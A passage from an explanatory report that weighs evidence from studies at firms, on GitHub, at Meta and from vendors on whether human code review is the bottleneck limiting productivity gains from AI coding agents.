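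Developers can also lose time when they use an agent to write the first version. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a study at a robotics company in which two developers tried each of six tasks with an agent and two tried it without AI. On the first day, developers with the agent finished 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit, and those without AI finished 9. On one task, both developers with the agent ran out of time at 60 minutes, while the other two needed 38 and 42. The agent did help with writing documentation. Neither pair finished in time, but only the agent's versions met part of the requirements. With so few people, one developer's performance could change these numbers considerably.

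More capable agents don't necessarily make checking easier. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot on code for statistical analysis. The agent eliminated almost all the failures in which the code crashed or left out a result, but only about half of those in which the code ran and returned a wrong number. A crash takes seconds to notice, while finding a wrong number may require redoing part of the analysis. Code from such an agent therefore needs less repair on average, but the remaining errors are mostly the kind that take longest to find.

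### What developers report

METR (2026) has also begun to survey people about their AI use, and describes surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. In its first trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. Surveys are better for learning which parts of the work people find slow.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. In the second round, 82 percent said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six development tasks on which the average answer showed no time saved. One developer said that checking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain now took longer. Others had become less cautious and checked less than they used to.

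*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied 404 engineers over five weeks at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. It compared how many tokens (the small units of text by which AI companies bill) the engineers used with how many commits (saved changes to the company's code) they made. A week in which an engineer used twice as many tokens had only about 10 percent more commits.

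A shortage of checking time is one of many possible explanations for this pattern. Engineers also used the agents for research, data analysis and planning, which need not lead to any commits, and the records don't show how long anyone spent checking. The number is therefore weak evidence about whether checking limits output, and it doesn't measure how much code reaches users. Demirer and colleagues find that large gains on individual tasks have only partly translated into shipped software.

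In a separate, anonymous survey at the company, 412 respondents answered more direct questions about time. Technical staff said in 91 percent of their evaluations of coding agents that the agent had saved them time that week, and the median saving was 10 hours. Sixty-seven answers described what had taken up extra time. Of these, 49 percent mentioned wrong or low-quality output, 24 percent mentioned problems such as setup and outages, 21 percent mentioned prompting and steering, and 18 percent mentioned verifying the output. One respondent had found that prompting and reviewing could take more time than the agent saved. But people who complained of bad output reported about the same overall savings as everyone else.

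Those savings leave out the time other people spend dealing with AI output. Of the 299 respondents who answered the question, 55 percent said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Among team leads the share was 73 percent. Respondents could have been wrong about what was AI-generated, and the 1.6 hours cannot be subtracted from the 10 hours saved, because the two figures come from different groups. Even so, a developer who passes on a poorly checked draft can report saving time even though the draft takes up a colleague's time.

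### How much of the slowdown was checking

The screen recordings from METR's first trial allow a rough estimate of how much checking contributed to the slowdown. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, a 19 percent slowdown means it took 119 with AI. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 11 of those minutes, or 9 percent. Without that work, and with everything else unchanged, the task would still have taken 108 minutes. Checking in this narrow sense can therefore account for a little over half of the slowdown.

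That share is very uncertain because the slowdown is. If the slowdown was 2 percent, the low end of METR's interval, removing the same 9 percent of time would have turned the loss into a saving of 7 percent. If it was 39 percent, the high end, the developers would still have been 26 percent slower. The 9 percent also leaves out some checking, because the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately. Time that developers spent running AI-written code to see whether it worked was probably counted under that label.

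Much of the remaining loss probably came from output that developers rejected. They rejected more than half of what the AI produced, and each time they lost the time spent prompting, waiting and reading. In the 60-minute example with a 26-minute check, halving the checking time would save 13 minutes, and halving the chance of failure would save 12. So a more reliable model could have helped METR's developers about as much as a faster way to check its work.

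METR's trial counted the author's time but not the reviewer's, so a change that saved its author an hour but added 90 minutes to the review would have counted as a gain. After a colleague's review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they could not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

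## How much extra code becomes finished software

METR's trials timed single tasks, so they don't show how much AI-written code reaches users. Two large studies from 2026, one of teams at about 700 firms and the other of individual developers on GitHub, found that coding rose far more than finished software did. It is harder to establish that human review caused this gap.

### Records from some 700 firms

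*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. They include the code that engineers submit, the tasks they close, their calendars, and their use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The paper can therefore follow work inside private firms from the first lines of code to the finished feature.

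The measure of finished work comes from Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. A Jira issue is one piece of work, such as the time-zone reminder, and an epic is a whole project or feature. A team resolves an issue once the code is running for users, so resolved issues are a close measure of finished output.

Chen and Stratton estimate AI's effect by difference-in-differences, which compares the change among firms that adopted a tool with the change among firms that had not yet adopted it. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in January and goes from 100 resolved issues a month to 115, while a firm without them goes from 100 to 108. Assuming the first firm would also have gained 8 issues without agents, their estimated effect is 7 extra resolved issues a month. Because firms adopted at different times, a late adopter can serve as the comparison for an early one during the months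 before the late adopter starts using agents.

The estimate depends on that assumption. Chen and Stratton point out that firms gather information, seek security and legal approval and run pilots before they buy an AI tool, and that some take much longer than others for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth. That is plausible, but a firm might also buy agents just as it starts an ambitious product or reorganises its teams, and the estimate would then include the effects of those changes. The comparison group also shrinks as firms adopt agents. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the firms had done so by March 2026, so results for the latest months depend on a small number of firms.

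Chen and Stratton date adoption for whole firms, using AI usage data and GitHub activity, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. They count a firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tool. This lowers their estimates of the coding gains, and is probably why those gains are at the lower end of the range in other recent studies.

### The first results and the revision

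Firms that adopted AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types or answer questions in a chat, wrote 12 percent more lines of code and opened 5 percent more pull requests, but both increases could be due to chance. Agents had larger effects, raising lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Yet resolved issues and epics rose only slightly, again by amounts that could be due to chance, and the data ruled out an increase in output of more than 12 percent.

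Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms had put the extra code into bigger issues, which a simple count would miss. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. There is also no clear evidence that firms used the gain to cut staff. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment, though engineering staff could have fallen by as much as 13.8 percent.

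Review slowed down. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers left 35 percent more comments on each pull request, and the share on which they asked for corrections nearly doubled. The proportion of employees who reviewed code rose by 14 percent.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November with data to August 2026. The table's figures for the revision come from a newsletter article about it, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Neither version has been peer reviewed.

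| After firms adopted coding agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Delay in review | +49%, submission to merge | +56.1%, submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above 12 percent, the maximum that the earlier data allowed, so it is no longer safe to cite this study as showing that agents add no finished work. The estimate could have changed because agents improved between March and August, because firms had more time to learn how to use them, or because the sample lost 63 firms.

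A "borderline" result also leaves a wide range of possible effects. If the confidence interval is symmetrical and starts near zero, it reaches about 27 percent. At the low end, the extra pull requests led to almost no additional finished work, while at the high end, finished work rose about three-quarters as much as pull requests did.

The two measures of delay also differ, so the increase from 49 to 56.1 percent doesn't show that review got slower between March and August. In the revision, the wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9 percent and active review time by 58.5 percent. Their total should then have grown by more than 58 percent, not 56.1, so the three figures probably cover slightly different sets of pull requests.

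### Whether slower review explains the gap

A longer wait doesn't explain much of the gap by itself. If every change takes 3.45 days longer to merge, the firm loses about three and a half days of finished work once, when the delay begins. After that it finishes as much each month as before, so it loses less than 1 percent of a year's output. With 23 percent more pull requests arriving and each staying open 49 percent longer, a firm would have about 83 percent more of them open on an average day. But the number merged each month should still rise by about 23 percent, unless authors abandon many of them or the backlog keeps growing.

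Review can limit output more permanently by taking people away from coding. In the revision, Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7 percent after adoption and review labour rose by 43.4 percent. Firms wrote 44 percent more lines with less coding labour, so each unit of that labour produced about 86 percent more. If nobody had moved and the extra coding hours had been equally productive, firms would have written 86 percent more code instead of 44 percent more. The move also suggests that review was scarce, because managers would be unlikely to shift engineers from coding to review unless they thought an hour of review was worth more.

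If developers spent the same total time on coding and review as before, these percentages imply that review rose from about a third of that time to about half. A third is high, because developers in Google's logs reviewed for 3.2 hours a week, which would be a third only if they coded for little more than six hours. More likely, either the Jellyfish estimate includes other work in review or the total time fell.

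Reviewers had more work partly because there were more pull requests and partly because a larger share were sent back for correction. Suppose a firm's reviewers used to send back 10 percent of pull requests and now send back 19 percent, roughly matching the near doubling in the March data. With 23 percent more pull requests, they must do about 37 percent more reviews. Some of the extra corrections may reflect stricter rules, though. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule slows review even if the code is no worse than before.

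Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it unread, but he changed his mind after reading the revision. He now thinks the typical firm puts more effort into review and that the bottleneck works as a safeguard, because pull requests rose sharply while bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. The labour estimates support only part of this. Review labour rose by 43.4 percent and pull requests by 35.7 percent, so labour per pull request rose by about 6 percent. Lines per pull request also rose by about 6 percent. Reviewers wrote many more comments, but they seem to have spent about as much time per line as before.

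The study also lacks records of outages, and bug reports are a poor substitute. Woodruff adds that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. So the results are consistent with adequate review at fairly well-run firms, but are weaker evidence about other firms.

These results meet only half of the test for a bottleneck. Firms wrote much more code but finished only a little more work, so more generation added little. It is unclear whether more reviewing capacity would have added more, because firms moved people into review at the same time as they produced more code. Nobody can observe what they would have finished with the same code and fewer or more reviewers. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* quotes a senior engineer from the interviews who said, more cautiously, that there is only ever one bottleneck and that faster coding moves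 it elsewhere. The new bottleneck could be review or a later step.

### The simulation to 2031

The revision ends with a simulation of the next five years. If coding speeds up while review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8 percent by 2031, or about 10 percent a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341.4 percent by 2031, or about 35 percent a year, which makes it 2.8 times as high as in the first case.

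The levelling off follows from the model's structure, much as unlimited AI effort raises output only to a ceiling when people's effort stays fixed. Chen and Stratton assume that coding and review are both necessary and that AI affects both the quantity and quality of what reaches reviewers. The simulation therefore gives an idea of the value of faster review if their account is right, but it is not evidence for that account. Five years is also a long time to extrapolate from a study whose main estimate changed so much with five more months of data.

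Woodruff worries about how executives will use the larger number. A firm can shorten the time to approval by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by raising the threshold for automatic approval. The simulation assumes that changes are still properly reviewed. If they are merely approved sooner, more errors reach users, and part of the extra output will later need repair.

### From lines of code to releases

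Demirer and colleagues find a similar loss among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They combine public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool, and separate three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone. They compare each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. This avoids comparisons with people who were using AI tools undetected, although other changes on GitHub over that year could still affect the result. The adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the comparison.

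With autocomplete alone, commits rose by about 40 percent. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The gains shrink at almost every step towards a release:

| Measure | Level with all three generations (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
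| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of this loss occurs before a colleague could review the code. Developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines but opened only 2.5 times as many pull requests, so lines per pull request rose almost sevenfold. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and developers may discard or rewrite much of it. A shortage of reviewers could explain only the later loss, between pull request and release, where pull requests per release rose 1.9-fold. That loss is still large, but this stage also includes testing, merging and deciding when to release.

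The sevenfold rise also contrasts with the firms in the Jellyfish data, where lines per pull request hardly changed. Code review may partly explain the difference. Engineers who know a colleague must read their changes have a reason to keep them short, but many projects on GitHub have only one developer.

Autonomous agents appear to have added very little to releases. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent, and the agents that work alongside developers raised them by another 20 percent. These gains compound to 32 percent, about the same as the cumulative effect of all three generations of tools. Autonomous agents also raised the number of commits, so their extra work must have gone into larger releases or into code that had not yet been released.

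Demirer and colleagues have probably updated these numbers since the May version. Infobae reports that the study covered more than 500,000 developers. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports increases of 240 percent for commits, 80 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases. If those figures are right, the gap between commits and releases is wider than in the May version, and the effect on releases is the same.

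Finished software also has to find users. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for downloading programs. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, more mildly on Google Play and very little on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional applications are poor or people need longer to discover them, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

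Across GitHub as a whole, merging has kept up fairly well with coding. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* relays GitHub's figures for the year to September 2026, in which commits rose about 166 percent, from 12.9 to 34.3 billion, and merged pull requests rose about 142 percent, from 538 million to 1.3 billion. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month, and fewer of them received any review. So AI-written code doesn't always cause long waits, and those in the Jellyfish data occur partly because firms require human review.

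### Other reasons for the gap

Issue counts may miss some of the extra output. An engineer who uses the time saved to write better tests and documentation improves the product without resolving more issues. Jellyfish raises this possibility in a commentary on a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper, and adds that AI-assisted pull requests in its earlier research contained 18 percent more code. A prediction of how long an issue should take would probably miss these improvements too, since such a prediction is more likely to capture the size of the task than the quality of the solution. But a large improvement in quality should eventually reduce bugs, and the revised paper found at most a slight fall in bug reports, so issue counts probably miss some of the gain but not most of it.

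Release counts are even less reliable, because one release can contain any number of changes. A project that publishes on the first of each month has 12 releases a year whether it merges 100 changes or 200. Batching could explain much of the drop from pull requests to releases on GitHub. It explains less in the Jellyfish data, because ten issues released together still count as ten. Octopus argues that review is not the constraint, but it sells deployment software, so it benefits commercially if customers look for the constraint in deployment.

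Builds and automated tests are a more likely bottleneck than the release date. CircleCI, a company that runs them for software teams, analysed 28 million automated workflows. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the total number of workflows rose by 59 percent, while the number on the main version of the code fell by 7 percent for the median team. Only 70.8 percent of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. These figures are consistent with code failing before or during integration, in which case another reviewer would help little. But the 59 percent is a total and the 7 percent describes a median team, so a few very active teams could account for much of the contrast. The figures also don't rule out review as the bottleneck, because changes that reviewers send back would be missing from the main version too.

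A team may also be limited by how quickly it decides what to build. If product managers define 50 issues a month, engineers who code twice as fast will still resolve about 50. ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* reports on an Atlassian survey in which half of the developers said they spent too much time finding information and attending meetings, and nearly three-quarters faced at least as much friction across their work as before. Atlassian sells Jira, so it also has a commercial interest in this subject.

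A simple shortage of decisions about what to build does not easily explain the slower reviews, because engineers with nothing new to build should have more time to read each other's code. But they might instead spend that time restructuring code that nobody asked them to change, and send those changes for review. The review queue would then be long, but adding a reviewer would not increase the number of resolved issues, because there would still be too few issues to resolve. Long queues alone are therefore not enough to establish a shortage of reviewing capacity for useful work.

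Old code is another common explanation. In *Why coding agents aren't delivering the promised gains for engineering*, Law argues that agents struggle with large, complex programs and that engineers then struggle to understand what the agents added. He quotes a figure that 79 percent of engineering leaders say their release cycles are no faster. Law is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Undo, which sells debugging tools. His explanation overlaps with the one about review, since a change to an old program takes longer to check, and in the Jellyfish data people who already know the code do most of the reviewing.

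If old code were the main obstacle, new projects should gain far more than established ones. The increase in new applications, compared with only 30 percent more releases, fits that prediction. But new applications also tend to have small teams and little formal review, so they would also gain more if review were the main obstacle. A better comparison would be between new and old projects at the same firm with the same approval rules.

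Weak demand can explain why total use of new applications stayed flat, since people have limited time for apps and better review won't give them more. It is a poor explanation for the small rise in releases, because developers released more applications despite the lack of users. Demand still matters for the productivity claim because, if nobody wants the additional software, removing a bottleneck in review would raise the number of finished changes without adding much useful work. Inside firms, demand is less directly linked to finished work, since an engineer may resolve issues for months before anyone knows whether customers care.

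Firms may need time to benefit from AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in American manufacturing with Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity and profits fell before longer-term gains appeared. Older businesses suffered the largest losses. Firms that used AI also accumulated more half-finished goods, somewhat like the growing number of open pull requests in software. The increase in resolved issues between the two versions of Chen and Stratton's paper could mean that software firms are on a similar path, or that agents improved. In either case, review may have been a real constraint in early 2026 and a weaker one later.

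None of these explanations excludes the others, and several probably operate at once.

### Evidence that would identify review as the cause

Broad surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. The engineering leaders who make up Law's 79 percent may have seen no faster releases because reviewers were short of time, builds failed or nobody had decided what to build next. A leader whose team releases on fixed dates would also report no faster releases, even if each one contained twice as much.

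Comparisons of teams that speed up their reviews come closer, but they require a good measure of output. Jellyfish compared 18 of its own developers who used Bugbot, an AI reviewer, with 54 who did not, over 53 days in early 2026. The users opened an average of 38.2 pull requests each, and the non-users 18.4. But the users' pull requests averaged 268 lines and the non-users' 1,481, so the non-users submitted about 2.7 times as many lines each. The users may have finished more work, or they may have divided the same work into smaller pieces. Jellyfish acknowledges that the two groups may also have differed before the comparison began, because it did not assign the tool at random.

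A large company could settle the matter with an experiment that randomly gives some teams extra hours from qualified reviewers, some a larger budget for coding agents, some both and some neither. If review is the bottleneck, extra reviewer hours should raise the number of resolved issues, and a larger agent budget alone should raise it very little. If the bottleneck is deciding what to build, neither should help much. If it is old code or failing builds, extra reviewer hours should again do little, and time spent repairing the code or the tests should do more.

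The company would have to follow the teams for long enough to count later repairs and outages. Otherwise a team could appear to gain reviewing capacity just by reading less. If the standard deviation of monthly resolved issues across teams were half the average, the company would also need about 390 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. It could use fewer teams if it adjusted for each team's earlier output, but 18 developers would still be far too few.

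An easier test could use existing records. The Jellyfish data include calendars as well as reviews, so a researcher could look for weeks in which a team's usual reviewer was unexpectedly away. The reviewer probably writes code too, so the researcher should compare those weeks with ones in which an equally experienced colleague who reviews little was away. If review is the bottleneck, the team should finish fewer issues when the reviewer is away than when the colleague is, and should not make up the difference later. If the team catches up soon after the reviewer returns, it had reviewing capacity to spare.

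## Approval without close reading

The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data did more reviewing to handle the extra code, and its changes took longer to merge. A team can instead avoid the wait by reading each change less closely, but it still has more code than its reviewers can properly check.

### How a shortage can hide

The team in the queue model receives 16 changes a day and can properly check ten. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, its reviewers have five hours a day for work that needs eight. They could read ten changes in full and leave six waiting, read ten in full and approve the other six at a glance, or spend just under 19 minutes on each and approve all 16. The three-hour shortage is visible in the growing list of open pull requests if changes wait, but it is easy to miss if reviewers read less, because the list stays short and few teams record how long anyone spent reading.

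Waiting times are therefore a poor guide to reviewing capacity. A manager who sees the average wait fall from three days to three hours may well conclude that the team can take on more coding agents, even if the wait fell because reviewers stopped reading the code closely. The unread code later leads to outages, repairs and hours of work for colleagues who have to figure it out.

The team is short of review capacity only if the changes it skims needed a closer reading. If six of the 16 changes correct the spelling of error messages, a glance is enough to check those six, and the team has all the capacity it needs. Anyone who claims that less careful review does harm also needs evidence about what a closer reading would have caught.

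### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* provides the most detailed record of thinner review, from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer issued a "2x" mandate, which asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with no cap on spending for AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

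Output per developer roughly doubled while total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, so the number of active developers must have grown about 1.5-fold. The number of reviewers grew by the same factor, so the company seems to have gained reviewers only as fast as it gained developers.

The study calls a review substantive if the human reviewer leaves at least one written comment, and calls an approval without any comment silent. The mix changed as follows:

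| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

Total review effort rose even though the share of pull requests that received a substantive review fell. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number that received a substantive review rose by two-thirds, from 39 to about 65, while the number that received no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Maintaining the earlier share of substantive reviews would have required about 121.

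Reviewers probably read less closely after the mandate. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and larger changes usually attract more comments, yet a smaller share of pull requests drew any. An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading, and half of all pull requests received one even before the mandate. Colleagues may also have commented less because the AI reviewer had already made the routine remarks about naming and style.

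Waiting times are the clearest sign that review was still scarce after overall delays fell. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests received a substantive review. Among those that did, the threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

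### How much of the extra load AI caused

AI is responsible for the reviewers' extra load only to the extent that it caused the extra pull requests. The researchers estimated this by difference-in-differences, with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same as the comparison. The result depends heavily on the exact method:

| Method | Effect of adoption on monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| One company-wide shift at the mandate | +42% |
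| Separate adjustment for every calendar month | +22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna, comparing only with people who had not yet adopted | +18%, could be chance |
| Borusyak, with the same restriction | +14%, borderline |

Each estimate averages the small gain in the first months after adoption with the larger gain in later months. For a developer with the level of use typical in April 2026, the researchers' preferred estimate is 1.46 times the earlier output, and a less strict model gives 1.72 times. They note that heavy use may partly result from high output, because people who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines.

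The two lowest estimates exclude developers who already had AI from the comparison group. Output rose steeply in early 2026 among people with and without AI, and these methods treat that shared rise as a time trend. The researchers think this understates an effect that grows with use. The comparison group also included some apparent AI users, since 36 of the 113 developers without recorded AI use had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. Counting them as adopters raises the 42 percent estimate to about 51 percent.

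All these estimates concern output. The figures on review come from one company over time, with no comparison group, so they can't establish that AI adoption made review less thorough. Managers chose to introduce AI review and automatic approval. If they had instead limited open pull requests or given engineers credit for reviewing, the same tools might have led to longer waits.

### What a flat revert rate can show

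The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. It should have risen if thinner review had let many more broken changes through. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to an estimated 1.8 times theirs.

The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-labelled changes. In the week after such a change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The researchers could not tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change or something else.

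These results are fairly good evidence against a sudden jump in broken releases, but much weaker evidence about rare or slow harm. If a company merges 10,000 changes and reverts 200 of them, reverting two more that exposed customers' data would raise the revert rate only from 2 to 2.02 percent. Engineers also fix many errors with a new change instead of a revert, and they can't undo a flaw that nobody has found. Most of the AI-written code in the study was only months old when the data ended.

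A flat revert rate could also mean that close reading never prevented many reverts, perhaps because automated tests already caught most of the errors that show up quickly. In that case, the company gave up little protection against those errors. It could still have lost the shared knowledge of the code that review spreads, which the revert rate doesn't measure.

### Why other firms reviewed more thoroughly

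These findings don't necessarily contradict Chen and Stratton's data, in which reviewers left more comments per pull request and took longer. The average number of comments can rise while the share of pull requests with any comments falls. If 39 of 100 pull requests have four comments each, there are 156 comments. If only 21 have comments, but those have ten each, there are 210, or 35 percent more.

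Something similar may have happened at the "2x" company. After the mandate, the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests rose, even though the share with a substantive review fell. AI-labelled changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9 percent more comments, but no more rounds of correction. Reviewers may therefore have read a few changes more carefully and let many others through, which would be sensible if they picked the right ones to read carefully.

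The two studies also cover very different increases in work. Chen and Stratton estimate that pull requests rose by 23 to 36 percent after adoption, and a firm can meet such a rise by asking more people to review a little longer. At the "2x" company, each reviewer would have had to do about twice as much reviewing. They had little reason to, because the target counted the pull requests they merged and not those they reviewed for others. Approval rules probably mattered too. The "2x" company allowed changes to merge without human review, whereas a firm that requires a senior engineer to approve AI-written code will get longer waits instead.

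Comparing firms with similar growth in pull requests but different approval rules would help separate these explanations. If the rules are the main cause, firms that require human approval should have longer queues, and firms that don't should have more unread changes.

### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta's policy now exempts some changes from human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average number of lines in a change merged by a person grew by 105.9 percent in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51 percent. If the two increases apply to the same work, each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines for colleagues to read. They attribute over 80 percent of the rise in changes to coding agents. They also report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, but do not say by how much.

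Meta's response is a system called RADAR, which can approve and merge changes by itself. It first excludes sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting rules. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. Next, a language model checks the code for safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code, and for signs of risk, such as security flaws. Only the 5 percent of human-written changes with the lowest estimated risk qualify by default. For trusted automated sources, the limit is 50 percent. A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer.

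RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes had a third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate. But RADAR selects changes for low risk, so they would have a better record even without review. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest. A footnote apparently means that experts examined each incident and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That would be stronger evidence, but Adams and colleagues do not explain how the experts decided.

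The time saved is also unclear. Adams and colleagues report that median time to close fell by "over 330%", but no time can fall by more than 100 percent. They may mean that changes with human review took several times as long. They also report that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35 percent lower with RADAR.

Deliberately exempting changes from human review still has an advantage over skimming them. Meta decides in advance which changes need no human reading, so it can track their failures and stop approving changes from a source that causes trouble. When a reviewer skims a change and approves it, the record looks the same as if the reviewer had studied every line. If RADAR's checks are good enough, Meta also reduces the work that needs a person, which eases the shortage of human review as well as the delay.

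### What vendors and surveys report

Companies that sell measurement tools to software teams hold some of the largest data sets on review, and they profit when customers worry about it. The queue calculation used Faros AI's figures of 98 percent more merged pull requests and 91 percent longer reviews. These figures are widely cited, sometimes with credit to another firm. Nijat's *The PR Review Bottleneck* attributes the 91 percent to the 2026 report from the vendor LinearB. But Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both numbers as the company's own findings from over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, and Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* dates the analysis to July 2025.

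The company has since published larger increases. Faros' *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses data from 22,000 developers to compare each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was 441.5 percent longer, and pull requests merged without review by a person or an AI system rose by 31.3 percent. Reviews can evidently take longer even as more pull requests skip review. If the 31.3 percent is an increase in the number of unreviewed merges, though, part of it reflects more merging overall. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2 percent, so the unreviewed share would have risen by only about 13 percent. Other changes between the two periods could also have affected the results.

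Faros also reports that incidents per merged pull request rose by 242.7 percent and monthly incidents by 57.9 percent. Both figures could describe the same totals only if the number of merged pull requests had fallen by more than half, but developers merged more. The two figures probably summarise the organisations in different ways. The larger rise would be alarming if thinner review were the cause, but the figure is not safe to use without knowing how Faros calculated it.

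LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), which covers 8.1 million pull requests, separates changes by how much AI contributed. A quarter of the pull requests in each group exceeded these values:

| Type of pull request | Lines | Wait for a reviewer | Time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 157 | 201 minutes | 252 minutes |
| AI-assisted | 408 | 496 minutes | 194 minutes |
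| Written by an agent | 293 | 1,055 minutes | 382 minutes |

AI-assisted changes were 2.6 times as long as those without AI but cleared review in 23 percent less time. Less careful review would produce this pattern, but time in review includes hours when nobody was reading, so it doesn't measure how carefully anyone read. Agents' changes waited about five times as long for a reviewer and then took longer to review. These figures don't support the claim on LinearB's website that reviewers handle AI pull requests twice as fast once they start.

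Only 32.7 percent of the agents' changes merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4 percent of changes that people wrote. Reviewers can also cope with overload by ignoring changes, which protects users from bad code but wastes good code too. LinearB suggests that many of the agents' unmerged pull requests were low priority and had no owner to press for a decision.

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45 percent called reviewing capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 82 percent said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, conducted the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored it.

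But 58 percent said they understood the code's purpose without following every detail, and another 11 percent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Much of this manual review could therefore miss subtle mistakes. Reviewers may not be focusing on the riskiest changes either, since 68 percent of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. Only 22 percent said their organisations tracked defects that reached users, so most would struggle to tell whether less thorough review had done any harm.

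### Why people miss errors even when they check

More time will help reviewers who skim because they are busy, but it will be less help to those who stop paying attention because the work is usually right. Psychologists had studied both problems for decades before AI could write useful code.

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. Over a two-hour session, they missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second. The task never became harder, so the decline came from the watching. Someone who approves agents' changes all afternoon could well become less alert too, although programmers can take breaks and code is more interesting than a dial.

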